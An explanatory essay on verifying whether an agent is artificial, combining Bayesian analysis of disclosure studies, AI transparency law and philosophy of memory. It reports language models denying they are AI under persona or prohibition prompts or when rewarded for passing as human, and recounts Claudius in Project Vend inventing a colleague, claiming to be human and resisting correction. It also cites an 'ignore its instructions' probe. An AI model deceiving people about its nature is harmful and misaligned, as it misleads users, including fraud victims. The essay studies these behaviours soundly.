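# Verifying whether an agent is artificial when its own self-report may be unreliable

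## What it means for an agent to be artificial

An agent is something that acts and responds to what others do, such as a person, an animal, a warehouse robot, or a program that answers letters. An artificial agent is one that was made rather than born, regardless of its material. Verifying that an agent is artificial means showing this with evidence that someone else could check. The most convenient evidence is the agent's self-report, which is anything it says about its own nature, whether or not it was asked, but this can be false.

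*RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people question AI systems about their identity, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 503 people in the UK. Of these, 62.6% said they had at some time been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of the encounters they described took place in customer service, and few involved fraud. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, EU law has since 2 August 2026 required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people learn when they are interacting directly with one.

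Calling an agent artificial can be a claim about its history (it was made rather than born), its composition (it consists of machinery rather than flesh), or its control (software rather than a person is choosing its actions now). All three claims are true of the chatbot on a bank's website, and none is true of an ordinary person. Because the three are nearly always all true or all false, people tend to take evidence about one as evidence about all three.

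An agent can be artificial in its history, its composition or its control, and people who need to know whether an agent is artificial often need to know about only one of these. The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 17940* (2024) defines a "bot" as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person, which concerns only control. By contrast, Diller (2011) asks in *How to Detect an Android* how to tell humans from androids, meaning human-looking machines that are made of mechanical and electronic components and run themselves. That question involves history, composition and control at once.

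### Cases where the answers come apart

Researchers build mixed cases on purpose. Gillespie and Corti (2016), in *The Body That Speaks*, paired three kinds of body (mechanical, virtual and human) with two sources of speech (human and artificial), and each of the six combinations turned out to match an existing experimental method. Their scheme covers composition and control. With history added, the cases that matter most look like this:

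| What the observer meets | History | Composition | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated robot | made | machinery | a person |
| Person reading out a model's words | born | flesh | software, for the words |
| Manufactured being of living tissue | made | flesh | its own brain |
| Copy of a human brain running on a computer | made | machinery | software modelled on a person |

A remotely operated robot's composition can easily mislead people about what controls it. In the experiment behind *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), an operator secretly drove a small robot from a desk three metres away, and the participants took it to be autonomous. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a guide to the EU rules from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, lists a robot with visible mechanical parts among the cases where a notice is unnecessary because the person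 is obviously dealing with an AI. That may be sensible as a rule about notices, but visible mechanical parts don't show what controls the robot. It is also debatable whether the agent here is the robot or the operator. The three answers avoid that choice by recording both that the body was manufactured and that a human controls it.

A person can also speak words that a machine produced. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) had a graduate student wear an earpiece and repeat a chatbot's replies during ten-minute conversations with people who believed they were meeting another participant. Only 3 of 20 said afterwards that they felt they had spoken to a computer or robot, compared with 14 of 21 who had the same kind of conversation with the replies shown on a screen. The chatbots of 2015 were poor at conversation, and 15 of the 20 suspected that the student was acting or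 following a script. They noticed that something was wrong with the words but, because they were facing a human, attributed it to a human cause.

An agent can be artificial and still be made of living tissue. Ross (2024), in *Can the prescience of Blade Runner engender a deeper understanding*, describes xenobots, tiny synthetic life forms that a microsurgeon assembles from frog cells, following a design produced by an AI on a supercomputer. Scientists disagree about whether to call them organisms, robots or something else. The replicants of *Blade Runner* are also man-made and wholly biological, but human-sized. A doctor who checked a replicant for motors and wiring would correctly find none, but would not learn from this whether it was man-made.

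A running copy of a brain is still hypothetical, although the neuropsychologist Chris Frith told Ross that someone who knew how the brain works could in principle build something like it in silicon. The hardest question about such a copy is whether software or a person controls it. Software would choose its actions, but a good copy would choose what the original person would have chosen, and anyone who thinks the copy *is* that person will want to say that a person is in control. The copy's history is easier to settle, because engineers would have made it on a certain day, even if it vividly remembered being born many years before.

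Control also differs from the other two in that it can change from one minute to the next. An employee can take over a chat from a program halfway through, and the words "substantially all" in the Californian definition allow for accounts that are mostly but not always automated. A finding about control therefore holds only for the period in which someone checked it, whereas a correct finding about history stays correct.

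### Why history is the hardest to check

Composition and control are facts about the present, so an examiner with enough access can test them directly, for example by taking a tissue sample or by cutting a robot's radio link to see whether it stops. The examiner can only infer an agent's history from the traces it left, which may be missing or faked.

The perfect forgery is the standard illustration of how two things can differ only in their origin. The philosopher Nelson Goodman held that painting is an art in which "even the most exact duplication" of a work does not count as genuine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics*. Only the canvas that Raphael painted in 1505 is the *Madonna del Granduca*. The philosopher Gregory Currie imagined a machine that copies paintings molecule by molecule. No instrument could distinguish its copy from the original,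 but Raphael would still not have painted the copy. Provenance could settle which canvas is his, because it is the record of where a thing came from (and, for an agent, of who controls it).

Goodman argued that a viewer who knows that one of two pictures is a copy has reason to keep looking, since practice may reveal differences that nobody can see today. "Indistinguishable" usually means indistinguishable to particular people using particular instruments. Most real imitations, of paintings or of people, differ from the originals in ways that could be found, so tests of behaviour and of the body can often detect them, though they could not detect a molecule-by-molecule copy.

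Philosophers of mind have imagined exact physical duplicates of people. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and at the same moment turns a nearby tree into his exact physical double. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) quotes his verdict alongside Millikan's own earlier one on a double that forms by cosmic accident. Davidson thought his replica could not recognise his friends or mean anything by the sounds it made, and Millikan thought hers would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes, in both cases because the double had the wrong past. One may well doubt that so much depends on the past, but the problem for an examiner requires only that two bodies can be physically identical now and have come about in entirely different ways.

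Davidson's double also shows that "made" and "born" do not cover everything, since nobody made it and nobody gave birth to it. More ordinary things can be hard to classify too. On the usual philosophical definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry, an artifact is something that someone intentionally produced for a purpose by modifying some material. If two identical paths run from a kitchen to a vegetable garden, one worn by habit and the other trodden on purpose, only the second is an artifact, and it is hard to see why the difference matters. The anthropologist Dan Sperber concluded from domesticated plants and animals, which are products of both nature and human design, that "artifact" has no useful theoretical definition.

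Some agents are clearly artificial and others clearly are not. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text and then to converse and act, has no parents. A child conceived with medical help at a time its parents chose still grew from them. Xenobots fall in between. They can replicate spontaneously, so a surgeon assembled the parent clump of cells but not its offspring. For an agent like that, it is better to record how it came about than to argue over whether to call it artificial.

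"Artificial" describes how an agent came to exist, not whether it is conscious. Susan Schneider, who directs the Center for the Future Mind, told Ross that she worries about the lack of any feasible test for machine consciousness. Josh Bongard, one of the makers of xenobots, considers consciousness an illusion and said that people simply assume that other people, bats and bacteria are or are not conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulation of thinking shares only a pattern with the thinking brain, and so does not explain how the brain produces thought. Even if that is an argument against conscious software, it does not apply to a manufactured being with a living brain. So proof that an agent is artificial would not show that it feels nothing, and evidence that it feels something would not show that it was born. Its moral status is a separate question.

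### How a self-report goes wrong

Suppose that an agent says "I am human" and is not. There are four ways this can come about.

The agent may be lying about whether it is artificial, as a fugitive replicant would. Because a liar knows the truth, pressure or careful cross-examination may get the agent to reveal it.

An agent asked whether it is artificial may answer as it was instructed to. Companies that deploy language models normally give them a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the user's first message. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) compared plain prompts ("You are a helpful assistant"), role-playing prompts ("You are a female called Jane") and prompts that prohibited the model from admitting to being an AI. Models often disclosed what they were under plain prompts, much less often in a role, and hardly ever under a prohibition. In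 *RealityTest*, a single prohibition pushed the disclosure rate below 30% even in the models that otherwise disclosed most. Answers given under such instructions mainly reflect the instructions, not what the agent is. Gausen and colleagues would excuse some of these answers because they distinguish a role, which a system can perform, from its identity, which is a fact. On their account, a model playing Jane may say that she is a woman but should not say that she is human.

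An agent may be sincerely mistaken about whether it is artificial. Rachael in *Blade Runner* initially does not know that she is a replicant, and a copy of a human brain would remember a childhood. In such cases a test for lying would mislead, because the agent would pass it despite being wrong.

Finally, the agent may be repeating words without any access to the fact. Corti and Gillespie describe many older chatbots as matching patterns in the user's words to replies a programmer wrote beforehand. If the stored reply to "are you human?" is "of course", the answer has no connection with what the program is. The same is true if the stored reply is "no, I'm a robot", even though that answer happens to be correct. The line between this failure and an honest mistake depends partly on one's theory of mind. If Davidson's double talks about the day of its birth, someone who grants it beliefs will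 say it is wrong about itself, whereas Davidson would have to say it is only making noises.

An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. A manufactured being of living tissue could truthfully call itself flesh and blood, and the operator of a remote robot could truthfully say that the thing in the room is a machine. Asking separately about history, composition and control is useful even when the agent is honest.

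### Putting numbers on the evidence

The four failures can produce the same sentence, so an examiner may be unable to tell them apart by that sentence alone. The examiner can hope to measure how often such a sentence, or any other piece of evidence, comes from artificial agents and how often from humans.

A test can err by judging an artificial agent to be human (a miss) or a human to be artificial (a false alarm). The base rate is the share of artificial agents among those being tested. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the agent is artificial divided by its probability if the agent is human. For the verdict "artificial", this is the share of artificial agents that the test catches (one minus the miss rate) divided by the false alarm rate. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the probability that the agent is artificial, and evidence with a ratio below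 1 lowers it.

The rule for using these quantities is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are what one should believe after seeing the evidence. The rule relating them follows from Bayes's theorem. The probability that the agent is artificial given the evidence is the prior probability that it is artificial, times the probability of the evidence from an artificial agent, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The same formula holds for "human", and dividing the first expression by the second cancels the overall probability.

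Real error rates show how the rule works. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026) reports an experiment in which 9,341 people in six countries watched videos of robots and judged whether a human was operating them remotely. Because the question is who controls the robot, "artificial" here means only "run by software". Viewers who received no explanation were right about 64.7% of the remotely operated robots and 44.6% of the others. If every wrong answer counts as the opposite judgement, the false alarm rate is 35.3% and the miss rate is 55.4%. The verdict "run by software" then has a likelihood ratio of 44.6 ÷ 35.3, or about 1.26.

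If half the robots in a collection of videos run on software, the prior odds that a given robot does are 1 to 1. After a viewer's verdict of "software", the odds are 1.26 to 1, a probability of 56%. After a verdict of "remotely operated" (ratio 55.4 ÷ 64.7, or 0.86), the probability is 46%. Either verdict changes the probability by only a few points. The overall accuracy that Nakajima reports, 52.4%, is less informative than the two separate rates because it would change with the mix of videos even if viewers judged the same way.

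Even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the agents it flags if few agents are artificial. A test that errs 5% of the time in each direction gives the verdict "artificial" a likelihood ratio of 19. If half the agents tested are artificial, that verdict is right 95% of the time. If one in a hundred is artificial, the prior odds of 1 to 99 become posterior odds of 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. In a population of 10,000, the test would flag 95 of the 100 artificial agents and 495 of the 9,900 humans. The base rate is often unknown, and then the most useful thing a tester can publish is the likelihood ratio, which readers can multiply by the prior odds that fit their own situation.

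## Asking the agent what it is

The easiest way to find out whether an agent is artificial is to ask it. How informative the answer is depends on how often artificial agents admit that they are artificial and how often humans claim to be machines. Researchers have measured the first rate for many language models, and it varies widely with the model, its instructions and the wording of the question. Estimates of the second rate are still mostly guesswork.

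### How people ask

For *RealityTest*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recruited 784 people in 49 countries. Each read or heard four imagined conversations in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi or French. In one, "Charlie" from a children's charity texts to ask for a monthly donation, replies almost instantly and reassures the person at every hesitation. The participants then wrote or spoke what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, producing 3,152 messages.

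Only 31% of the messages asked directly ("Are you an AI?"). Another 18% asked about a personal life ("Are you married?"), 11% asked for something a machine might be unable to do ("Can we video call?"), and 3% tried to trip up software, for instance by telling it to ignore its instructions and give a pancake recipe. The remaining 37% did not probe the other party's identity. Some of these continued or ended the conversation, some asked about the organisation, such as where it had got their number, and a few came from people who had misunderstood the task. Because everyone had been told to find out whether they were talking to an AI, the share who would ask outright in ordinary life may well be lower.

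People asked the agent directly what it was least often in the dating, social media and financial scam scenarios, which include those where people had the most to lose from a false identity. The researchers suggest that on a dating site the question risks offending a real match.

Indirect questions can also fail because a deployer can give a model an invented character with a spouse and a home town. The model can then answer yes to "Are you married?" even if it would have admitted to being an AI when asked outright. In the social media scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI in response to 61% of such personal questions, while Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

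### How often models admit it

The Institute next put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. A system prompt gave each model a role, such as customer service representative for a bank, but no instructions about revealing that it was an AI. Another language model sorted the responses into disclosures, evasions and human claims. Its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 305 responses.

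Disclosure rates ranged from 8% for Mistral Large to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5 among the text models, and from 10% to 57% among the speech models. The developer is only a rough guide, since OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time. Across all graded responses, 44.7% were disclosures, 35.0% were claims to be human and 20.3% were evasions, so models that failed to disclose usually claimed to be human.

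The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. The researchers estimated statistically how much of the variation in disclosure each factor explained. In text, wording explained 26%, the choice of model 18% and the language about 1%. In speech, wording explained 37% and the choice of model 10%, but "wording" there also includes the speaker's voice and intonation, because participants recorded their own questions. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed only about 40% of the time in response to the least effective phrasings.

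An examiner who has received a denial should therefore rephrase the question rather than repeat it. The Institute ran every combination of model, scenario and question five times in fresh conversations. For the text models, between 86% and 97% of the runs, on average, agreed with the majority outcome for that combination, so asking the same question again usually produced the same outcome.

The scenario also mattered, although no prompt mentioned disclosure. Text models disclosed in 72% of cases when collecting information, 40% in customer service, 23% when playing a financial scammer and 17% on a dating site, which is also where people were reluctant to ask. The length of the preceding conversation had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose more, less or just as often, depending on the topic.

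### Orders, roles and rewards

These rates describe models whose deployers have not tried to hide anything. To see what a deployer could do, the Institute varied the instructions given to the three best text models and the three best speech models. With no role, the six disclosed in 75% to 91% of cases. Giving them a role reduced this to 52% to 78%, and adding "Always stay in character" lowered the rates further. "Never say you are AI" brought them down to between 3% and 27%, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from nearly 90% with no role to below 5%.

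Telling a model to disclose that it is AI does not reliably override an instruction not to. The text models that Gausen and colleagues tested disclosed less than 1.5% of the time when prohibited from doing so. When the researchers put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" before the other instructions, disclosure stayed below 25%.

Persistence doesn't help much either. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a prompt that told them to keep up a human character. It then put five questions that an uneasy person might ask to each model, 20 times apiece in separate sessions. One question told the model that using AI to deceive people is unethical and that it should admit to being an AI. None of the models disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 responses. These models are old by now, but the newer ones that the Institute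 tested under a prohibition did only a little better.

A role can have much the same effect without any order to conceal. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave sixteen openly downloadable models one of four persona prompts: neurosurgeon, financial advisor, small business owner or classical musician. The same models also ran with an empty system prompt and with one that called them an AI assistant. Diep asked four questions, always in the same order, about where the model's knowledge came from, how it reasoned, what its limits were and how it could justify trusting its own judgement, but never asked whether it was an AI. A response counted as a disclosure if the model acknowledged being an AI in any way, for instance by mentioning its training data, even if it otherwise stayed in character.

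Models disclosed that they were AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of responses without a persona, but in only 36.2% with one. Models with a neurosurgeon persona disclosed in 3.8% of their first answers, which were about how they had acquired their knowledge. Some described a medical school, a residency and thousands of operations. Models with a financial advisor persona disclosed in 35.4% of their first answers, but the two prompts differ in more than the profession. The neurosurgeon prompt specified 25 years of experience at leading medical centres, whereas the advisor prompt mentioned only hundreds of clients. Model size was almost no help in predicting disclosure.

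Diep also tried to restore disclosure without removing the role. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" to the neurosurgeon prompt raised the disclosure rate only from 22.7% to 26.2%, while adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered the rate to 12.4%, presumably because roleplay seems to permit staying in character. The models could evidently already give the true answer, so a neurosurgeon's biography in the output reflects the prompt and is poor evidence that the model is confused about what it is.

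A system prompt that contains no persona and no prohibition on disclosing AI status removes one explanation for a false denial, but it does not make the agent's self-report reliable. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne found that all eight flagship models tested obeyed operators who told them to conceal that they were AIs. When operators gave no such instruction but the task rewarded passing as human, seven of the eight still claimed to be human.

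### The case of Claudius

In all of these experiments a prompt or a reward accounts for the false statement, but one well-known case is harder to explain. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the AI company and the evaluation company Andon Labs had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. They called the shopkeeper Claudius.

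On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius mentioned a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. Overnight it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry parcels, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a fictitious meeting with that team, where it was told that someone had altered it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius passed on this explanation, went back to work and stopped claiming to be human.

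It is unclear whether Claudius believed it was a person. For most of a day, its behaviour was consistent with its claim to be one. It resisted correction and wrote to security, as an alarmed employee might, which would have added nothing to a pretence. But ordinary beliefs change in response to evidence, and Claudius maintained its claim through several good objections, then dropped it because of a meeting that had not happened.

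Role-play is the second possible explanation, and Anthropic described the model as seeming to slip into the role of a real human. The date is suspicious, because in a trial of about a month, an overnight episode would include 1 April by chance only about one time in fifteen. A model that can see the date might take it as a cue to be silly without writing down any plan to do so. But the trouble began the day before, when the model invented a colleague, which is a common type of error for a language model and would make a weak joke. Anthropic did not think the episode was a prank, though it could not fully explain it.

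The model may have neither sincerely believed it was a person nor been secretly joking. A language model continues a text that includes its own earlier statements. Once that text mentioned a colleague called Sarah and a contract signed in person, the natural continuation was to write as somebody with a body, who might well own a blazer. The April Fool's story then gave the model a natural way to return the text to normal. This account covers most of the details without assuming a sincere belief or a hidden joke, so it seems the most likely of the three. It is still a guess about what happened inside the model, and it leaves open whether a model has any inner access to its own nature.

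Whichever of these accounts is right, an examiner would have had trouble with Claudius that morning. Looking for an instruction to hide that it was an AI would have missed the cause, and a test for lying could have worked only if the model was pretending. Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) calls the episode a "strange identity crisis". It describes many later blunders by Claudius, including an attempt to hire a security officer below the minimum wage, but no second claim to be human. By then Anthropic had switched to newer models, rewritten the instructions and added tools, so it is unclear which change helped, or whether the episode was just rare.

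### What a denial is worth

Suppose an examiner is equally likely to be dealing with a human or a known model, and asks directly which it is. Suppose also that humans say they are human 98% of the time and say they are machines the other 2%, as a joke or for some other reason. If the model is GPT-5.1 in one of the Institute's roles, it discloses that it is artificial 86% of the time and fails to do so 14% of the time. Failing to disclose then has a likelihood ratio of 14 ÷ 98, or 0.14, so even odds become 0.14 to 1 and the probability that the agent is artificial drops from 50% to 12.5%.

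If the model is GPT-4o, which discloses 13% of the time, the ratio is 87 ÷ 98 and the probability drops only to 47%. With a disclosure rate of 3%, the strongest effect the Institute found for "Never say you are AI", it drops to 49.7%, so the examiner learns almost nothing from a clear denial.

| How often the model discloses | Probability of AI if the agent does not disclose | Probability of AI if the agent says it is an AI |
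|---|---|---|
| 92% (Claude Haiku 4.5, with a role) | 7.5% | 97.9% |
| 86% (GPT-5.1, with a role) | 12.5% | 97.7% |
| 13% (GPT-4o, with a role) | 47.0% | 86.7% |
| 3% (lowest rate under a prohibition) | 49.7% | 60.0% |

The right-hand column uses the same assumptions. GPT-4o admits to being an AI 13% of the time, and only 2% of humans would claim to be one, so the likelihood ratio for an admission is 6.5. An admission raises the probability that the agent is an AI by 37 points, and a denial lowers it by 3.

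An admission is usually stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose machines disclose what they are at rate *d*, and humans claim to be machines at rate *h*. An admission multiplies the odds that the agent is artificial by *d* ÷ *h*, and a denial multiplies the odds that it is human by (1 − *h*) ÷ (1 − *d*). The first factor is larger when *d*(1 − *d*) is larger than *h*(1 − *h*), which happens when *d* is closer to one half than *h* is. If *h* is 2%, this holds for every disclosure rate between 2% and 98%, which includes every model that the Institute tested. Admissions are stronger because few people have any reason to call themselves machines, while a machine may have been told to call itself human. An admission is good evidence even if the agent doesn't understand what it is, as when a recorded voice says "I am an automated system."

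The 98% is an assumption, and it affects admissions much more than denials. If 5% of humans claimed to be machines, the probability that the agent is artificial would rise from 12.5% to 12.8% after a denial from GPT-5.1, but fall from 87% to 72% after an admission from GPT-4o. An admission may be very weak evidence where people gain something by passing for machines, as some did on the website Moltbook.

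If a model disclosed 1.5% of the time, less often than humans jokingly claim to be machines, an admission would be slight evidence that the agent is human. A model that never disclosed, like those in the romance scam study, would always deny being artificial, so a denial would raise the probability that the agent is artificial from 50% to 50.5%. That change is too small to act on, but it helps explain why an emphatic "of course I'm human" should not reassure anyone who suspects a scam.

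The calculation treats evasions and human claims alike, which wastes information. One in five responses in *RealityTest* was an evasion. If humans evade a direct question one time in ten, an evasion has a likelihood ratio of about 2 and raises the probability that the agent is artificial from 50% to 67%. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, and the true rate will differ from place to place. One of the online discussions collected for *RealityTest* was about call centre workers who are tired of customers mistaking them for AI, and a worker who is asked the question repeatedly may not answer politely.

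People also rarely know which model they might be talking to. The relevant disclosure rate is then an average over all the artificial agents they could encounter, under whatever instructions the deployers have given. These rates also go out of date as new models replace old ones.

### The rules that require disclosure

Legislators and developers have tried to raise disclosure rates by making someone responsible for disclosure. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to let people know that they are dealing with an AI. Providers are those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into use under their own name. They must give clear notice by the first interaction at the latest, so disclosure does not depend on anyone asking. Providers are exempt if it is obvious that the system is an AI. They are also exempt if the law authorises the system for detecting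 or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses it to report offences.

A separate duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form took effect for new systems in August 2026, on the same day as the duty to notify. For systems already on the market, it began on 2 December, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* briefing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these duties, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

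As the Commission reads it, the disclosure duty applies to providers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it, with some allowance for uses the provider could not foresee. It also requires providers to ensure that people receive the information throughout the system's life, whoever the deployer is. A chatbot probably could not meet that standard if its only safeguard were the model's tendency to disclose, because one sentence from a customer can switch that tendency off.

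California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, which took effect on 1 July 2019, is older and narrower. It defines a bot by whether a person controls the account. As passed in 2018, it forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, but someone who discloses the bot is not liable. The law seems not to cover a bot that lies about its nature only to keep a lonely person talking.

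Developers also set rules, both in the specifications that describe how a model should behave and in the policies that customers agree to. According to Wynne, these rules and those of the EU and US share the principle that people should know when they are talking to an AI. Yet all eight models in Wynne's study concealed that they were AI when an operator told them to, so an examiner cannot assume that a model follows its developer's rules.

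Gausen and colleagues argue that disclosure therefore has to be part of the model itself, because someone who builds a scam can leave out the "AI assistant" label and a phone call has nowhere to display one. They propose training models to keep disclosing that they are AI whatever persona they adopt, or attaching a filter that recognises questions about identity and corrects the output. They also considered a universal safe phrase that would force any model to disclose, but rejected it, partly because attackers would know which words to train the model to ignore. Their proposal would make deception harder, but it would do less about models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

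All of these rules influence honest deployers most. A bank will add the notice because it is easy to identify, has a regulator and has customers who might sue. Someone running a romance scam is already committing fraud, is hard to find, and would lose the victim by complying.

Suppose an examiner asks 100 humans, 50 machines that disclose 86% of the time, and 50 machines under orders to hide that disclose 3% of the time whether they are artificial. About 98 humans, 7 of the more open machines and 48 or 49 of the others will not say they are. Machines make up 36% of this group, and nearly nine in ten of those machines are under orders to hide. Now suppose a law makes the 50 more open machines announce themselves at the start. This helps because few people ask, but a third of the remaining 150 agents are machines. Asking those agents is almost useless, because machines still make up 33% of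 the ones that deny being artificial.

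## Whether an agent can tell from within that it is artificial

In *Blade Runner*, Rachael works for the company that makes replicants and believes she is human. Deckard, a policeman who hunts escaped replicants, interviews her at length and concludes she is one. "How can it not know what it is?" he asks Eldon Tyrell, the head of the company. Tyrell explains that a replicant with a past is emotionally steadier and easier to control. In Netrunner's *BR Multi Script*, a fan transcript comparing versions of the film, Deckard realizes Tyrell means memories.

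Rachael later comes to Deckard's flat with a photograph of herself and her mother. He starts a story about a spider that lived in a bush outside her window, and she finishes it, saying that an egg hatched and a hundred baby spiders ate their mother. Deckard tells her that the memories belong to Tyrell's niece. She already had suspicions, but the evidence that convinces her comes from outside her own mind. A near stranger knows things she seems never to have told anyone.

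### The argument from introspection

Deckard's question takes for granted that an agent can find out what it is by looking inward. Introspection is an agent's access to its own inner states, without outside observation or other people's word. The argument that it cannot reveal an agent's origin runs as follows:

1. Introspection reveals present experiences and apparent memories.
2. Whether an agent was made or born is a fact about its past. It is not a present experience, so only an apparent memory could reveal it from within.
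3. An apparent memory can come from a past that is not the agent's own.
4. A made agent and a born agent could therefore find exactly the same things on looking inward, so introspection cannot settle which of the two an agent is.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because an agent might reason from its present experiences to its origin. Susan Schneider attempts this in the answer discussed below. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Nobody remembers being born, so even a real childhood memory is only indirect evidence of a human origin, and it is no evidence if somebody could have implanted it.

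### Remembering someone else's past

Philosophers were discussing memories like Rachael's before the film existed. In *Persons and Their Pasts*, Shoemaker (1970) defined "quasi-memory" as knowledge of a past event that is like memory but requires only that "someone or other" was aware of the event at the time and that the present state came about because of that awareness. Ordinary remembering is the special case in which the witness and the rememberer are the same person. Shoemaker thought all actual quasi-memories are of this kind, but asked whether the world could have been different.

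Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a woman, Jane, who agrees to have some of Paul's memory traces copied into her brain. She wakes up seeming to remember marble paving, the cries of gulls and a white church against a dark thundercloud. Rachael is in Jane's position, except that nobody told her about the copying.

Parfit's definition of q-memory, as Lee sets it out in *q-Memory (Parfit)*, has three conditions. The agent has a belief about a past experience that seems like a memory, someone did have such an experience, and the belief depends on that experience in the way a memory would. Rachael's apparent memory of the spider meets all three. Davidson's lightning-made double fails the third, because its apparent memories resemble his only by accident. The medical training that some of Diep's language models described when told to play a neurosurgeon fails the second, because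 nobody had that training.

An examiner may expose an invented past by looking for the school or the street, but a quasi-memory is accurate about the events. If the examiner found the house and a neighbour who remembered the spider, Rachael's story would pass that check. The examiner would also have to ask whether Rachael was the child at the window.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of mistake Rachael makes. Shoemaker pointed out that if you accurately remember someone shouting, you may be wrong that it was John, but normally you can't be wrong that it was you. Copied memories seem to make that second error possible. Morgan denies this in *Memory without identity*. If a man judges that he is in pain when he really has an itch, and another person's pain is causing the itch, we wouldn't conclude that he had correctly detected a pain and mistaken whose it was. Morgan thinks we should treat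 copied memories the same way, so Rachael's memory has gone wrong, but she has not mistaken the niece for herself. The disagreement may matter a good deal for the theory of the self, but on either account Rachael's belief is false and nothing in the memory shows it.

Rachael may be unable to tell from how her memories feel that they aren't hers. In *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, Klein and Nichols describe a neurological patient who accurately remembered scenes from his past without any sense that the memories were his own. They conclude that one component of the mind supplies a memory's content and another supplies the sense that it is "mine". If so, a memory that feels like one's own may not be. The patient's case makes Rachael's more plausible but isn't an instance of it, because his own memories felt foreign to him, while she has someone else's memories and feels that they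 are hers.

The argument from introspection shows that a remembered childhood cannot prove a human origin, but it can still be evidence of one. Suppose that every human has childhood memories and that one artificial agent in ten has them too. Having such memories then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for being artificial, which lowers even odds to a probability of about 9%. If every artificial agent has them, the ratio is 1 and the memories are no help. How much Rachael should trust her memories therefore depends on what fraction of replicants Tyrell has given childhood memories, which she can't learn by introspection.

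### How people answer the question about themselves

The television series *Westworld*, in which androids gradually discover what they are, prompted the journalist Sophie Weiner to ask several thinkers how anyone knows that they are not a robot. In Weiner's *How Do We Know That We Aren't Actually Robots?*, the philosopher Evan Selinger accepts the conclusion of the argument above. He adds that asking other people brings no certainty, since they might be robots without knowing it. Giving birth would not settle the question either, because a sufficiently advanced maker could build a body that does that too. In practice, he says, we have to assume that we are what we take ourselves to be, or we would never get anything done.

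The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling thinks an intelligent robot would work out that it was artificial in two minutes, because it has no pulse or parents and doesn't eat, breathe or sleep. If it were made of living human flesh, Sterling says, it wouldn't be a robot.

Sterling and Selinger disagree less than they seem to. Taking your own pulse is an observation of your body that a doctor could make equally well, so Sterling has not shown that an agent can tell by introspection whether it is artificial. The case that matters here is a replicant, whose pulse reveals nothing about its history, and Sterling's last step settles that case by definition.

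David Auerbach, a writer and former software engineer, told Weiner that humans are too absurd to have been designed, since a designer who came up with Auerbach would be indistinguishable from capricious nature. This is a reason to doubt that anyone built us for a purpose, but it doesn't rule out a capricious designer, and Auerbach himself allows that we may "ultimately" be robots.

In practice, people know they were born because of outside evidence such as their parents' accounts, a birth certificate, a navel and family resemblance. Someone whose family told them the wrong birthday will sincerely report the wrong date, and introspection can't correct it. Selinger is right that this evidence falls short of certainty, but so does the evidence for almost everything else people know, and no one has yet manufactured a human being who could pass all these checks. Rachael also turns to outside evidence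 when she begins to doubt, but the photograph she brings is a forgery, or at least a picture of someone else's childhood.

### If you are conscious, are you not a machine?

Schneider, a philosopher, gave Weiner an answer that does rely on introspection. She suggested finding out whether machines can be conscious. If they can't, she argued, you are not a machine, because you can tell that you are conscious right now. The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its two premises.

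Experts disagree about whether machines can be conscious. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of perhaps the most popular scientific theory of consciousness, argued with two colleagues in 2017 that a few changes could make self-driving cars conscious (Schwitzgebel, 2026, *AI and Consciousness*). In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Prominent sceptics include the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block. Schneider's own later view also makes it harder to assume that machines are not conscious. In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, she holds that chatbots are not conscious but that other existing systems are "serious contenders".

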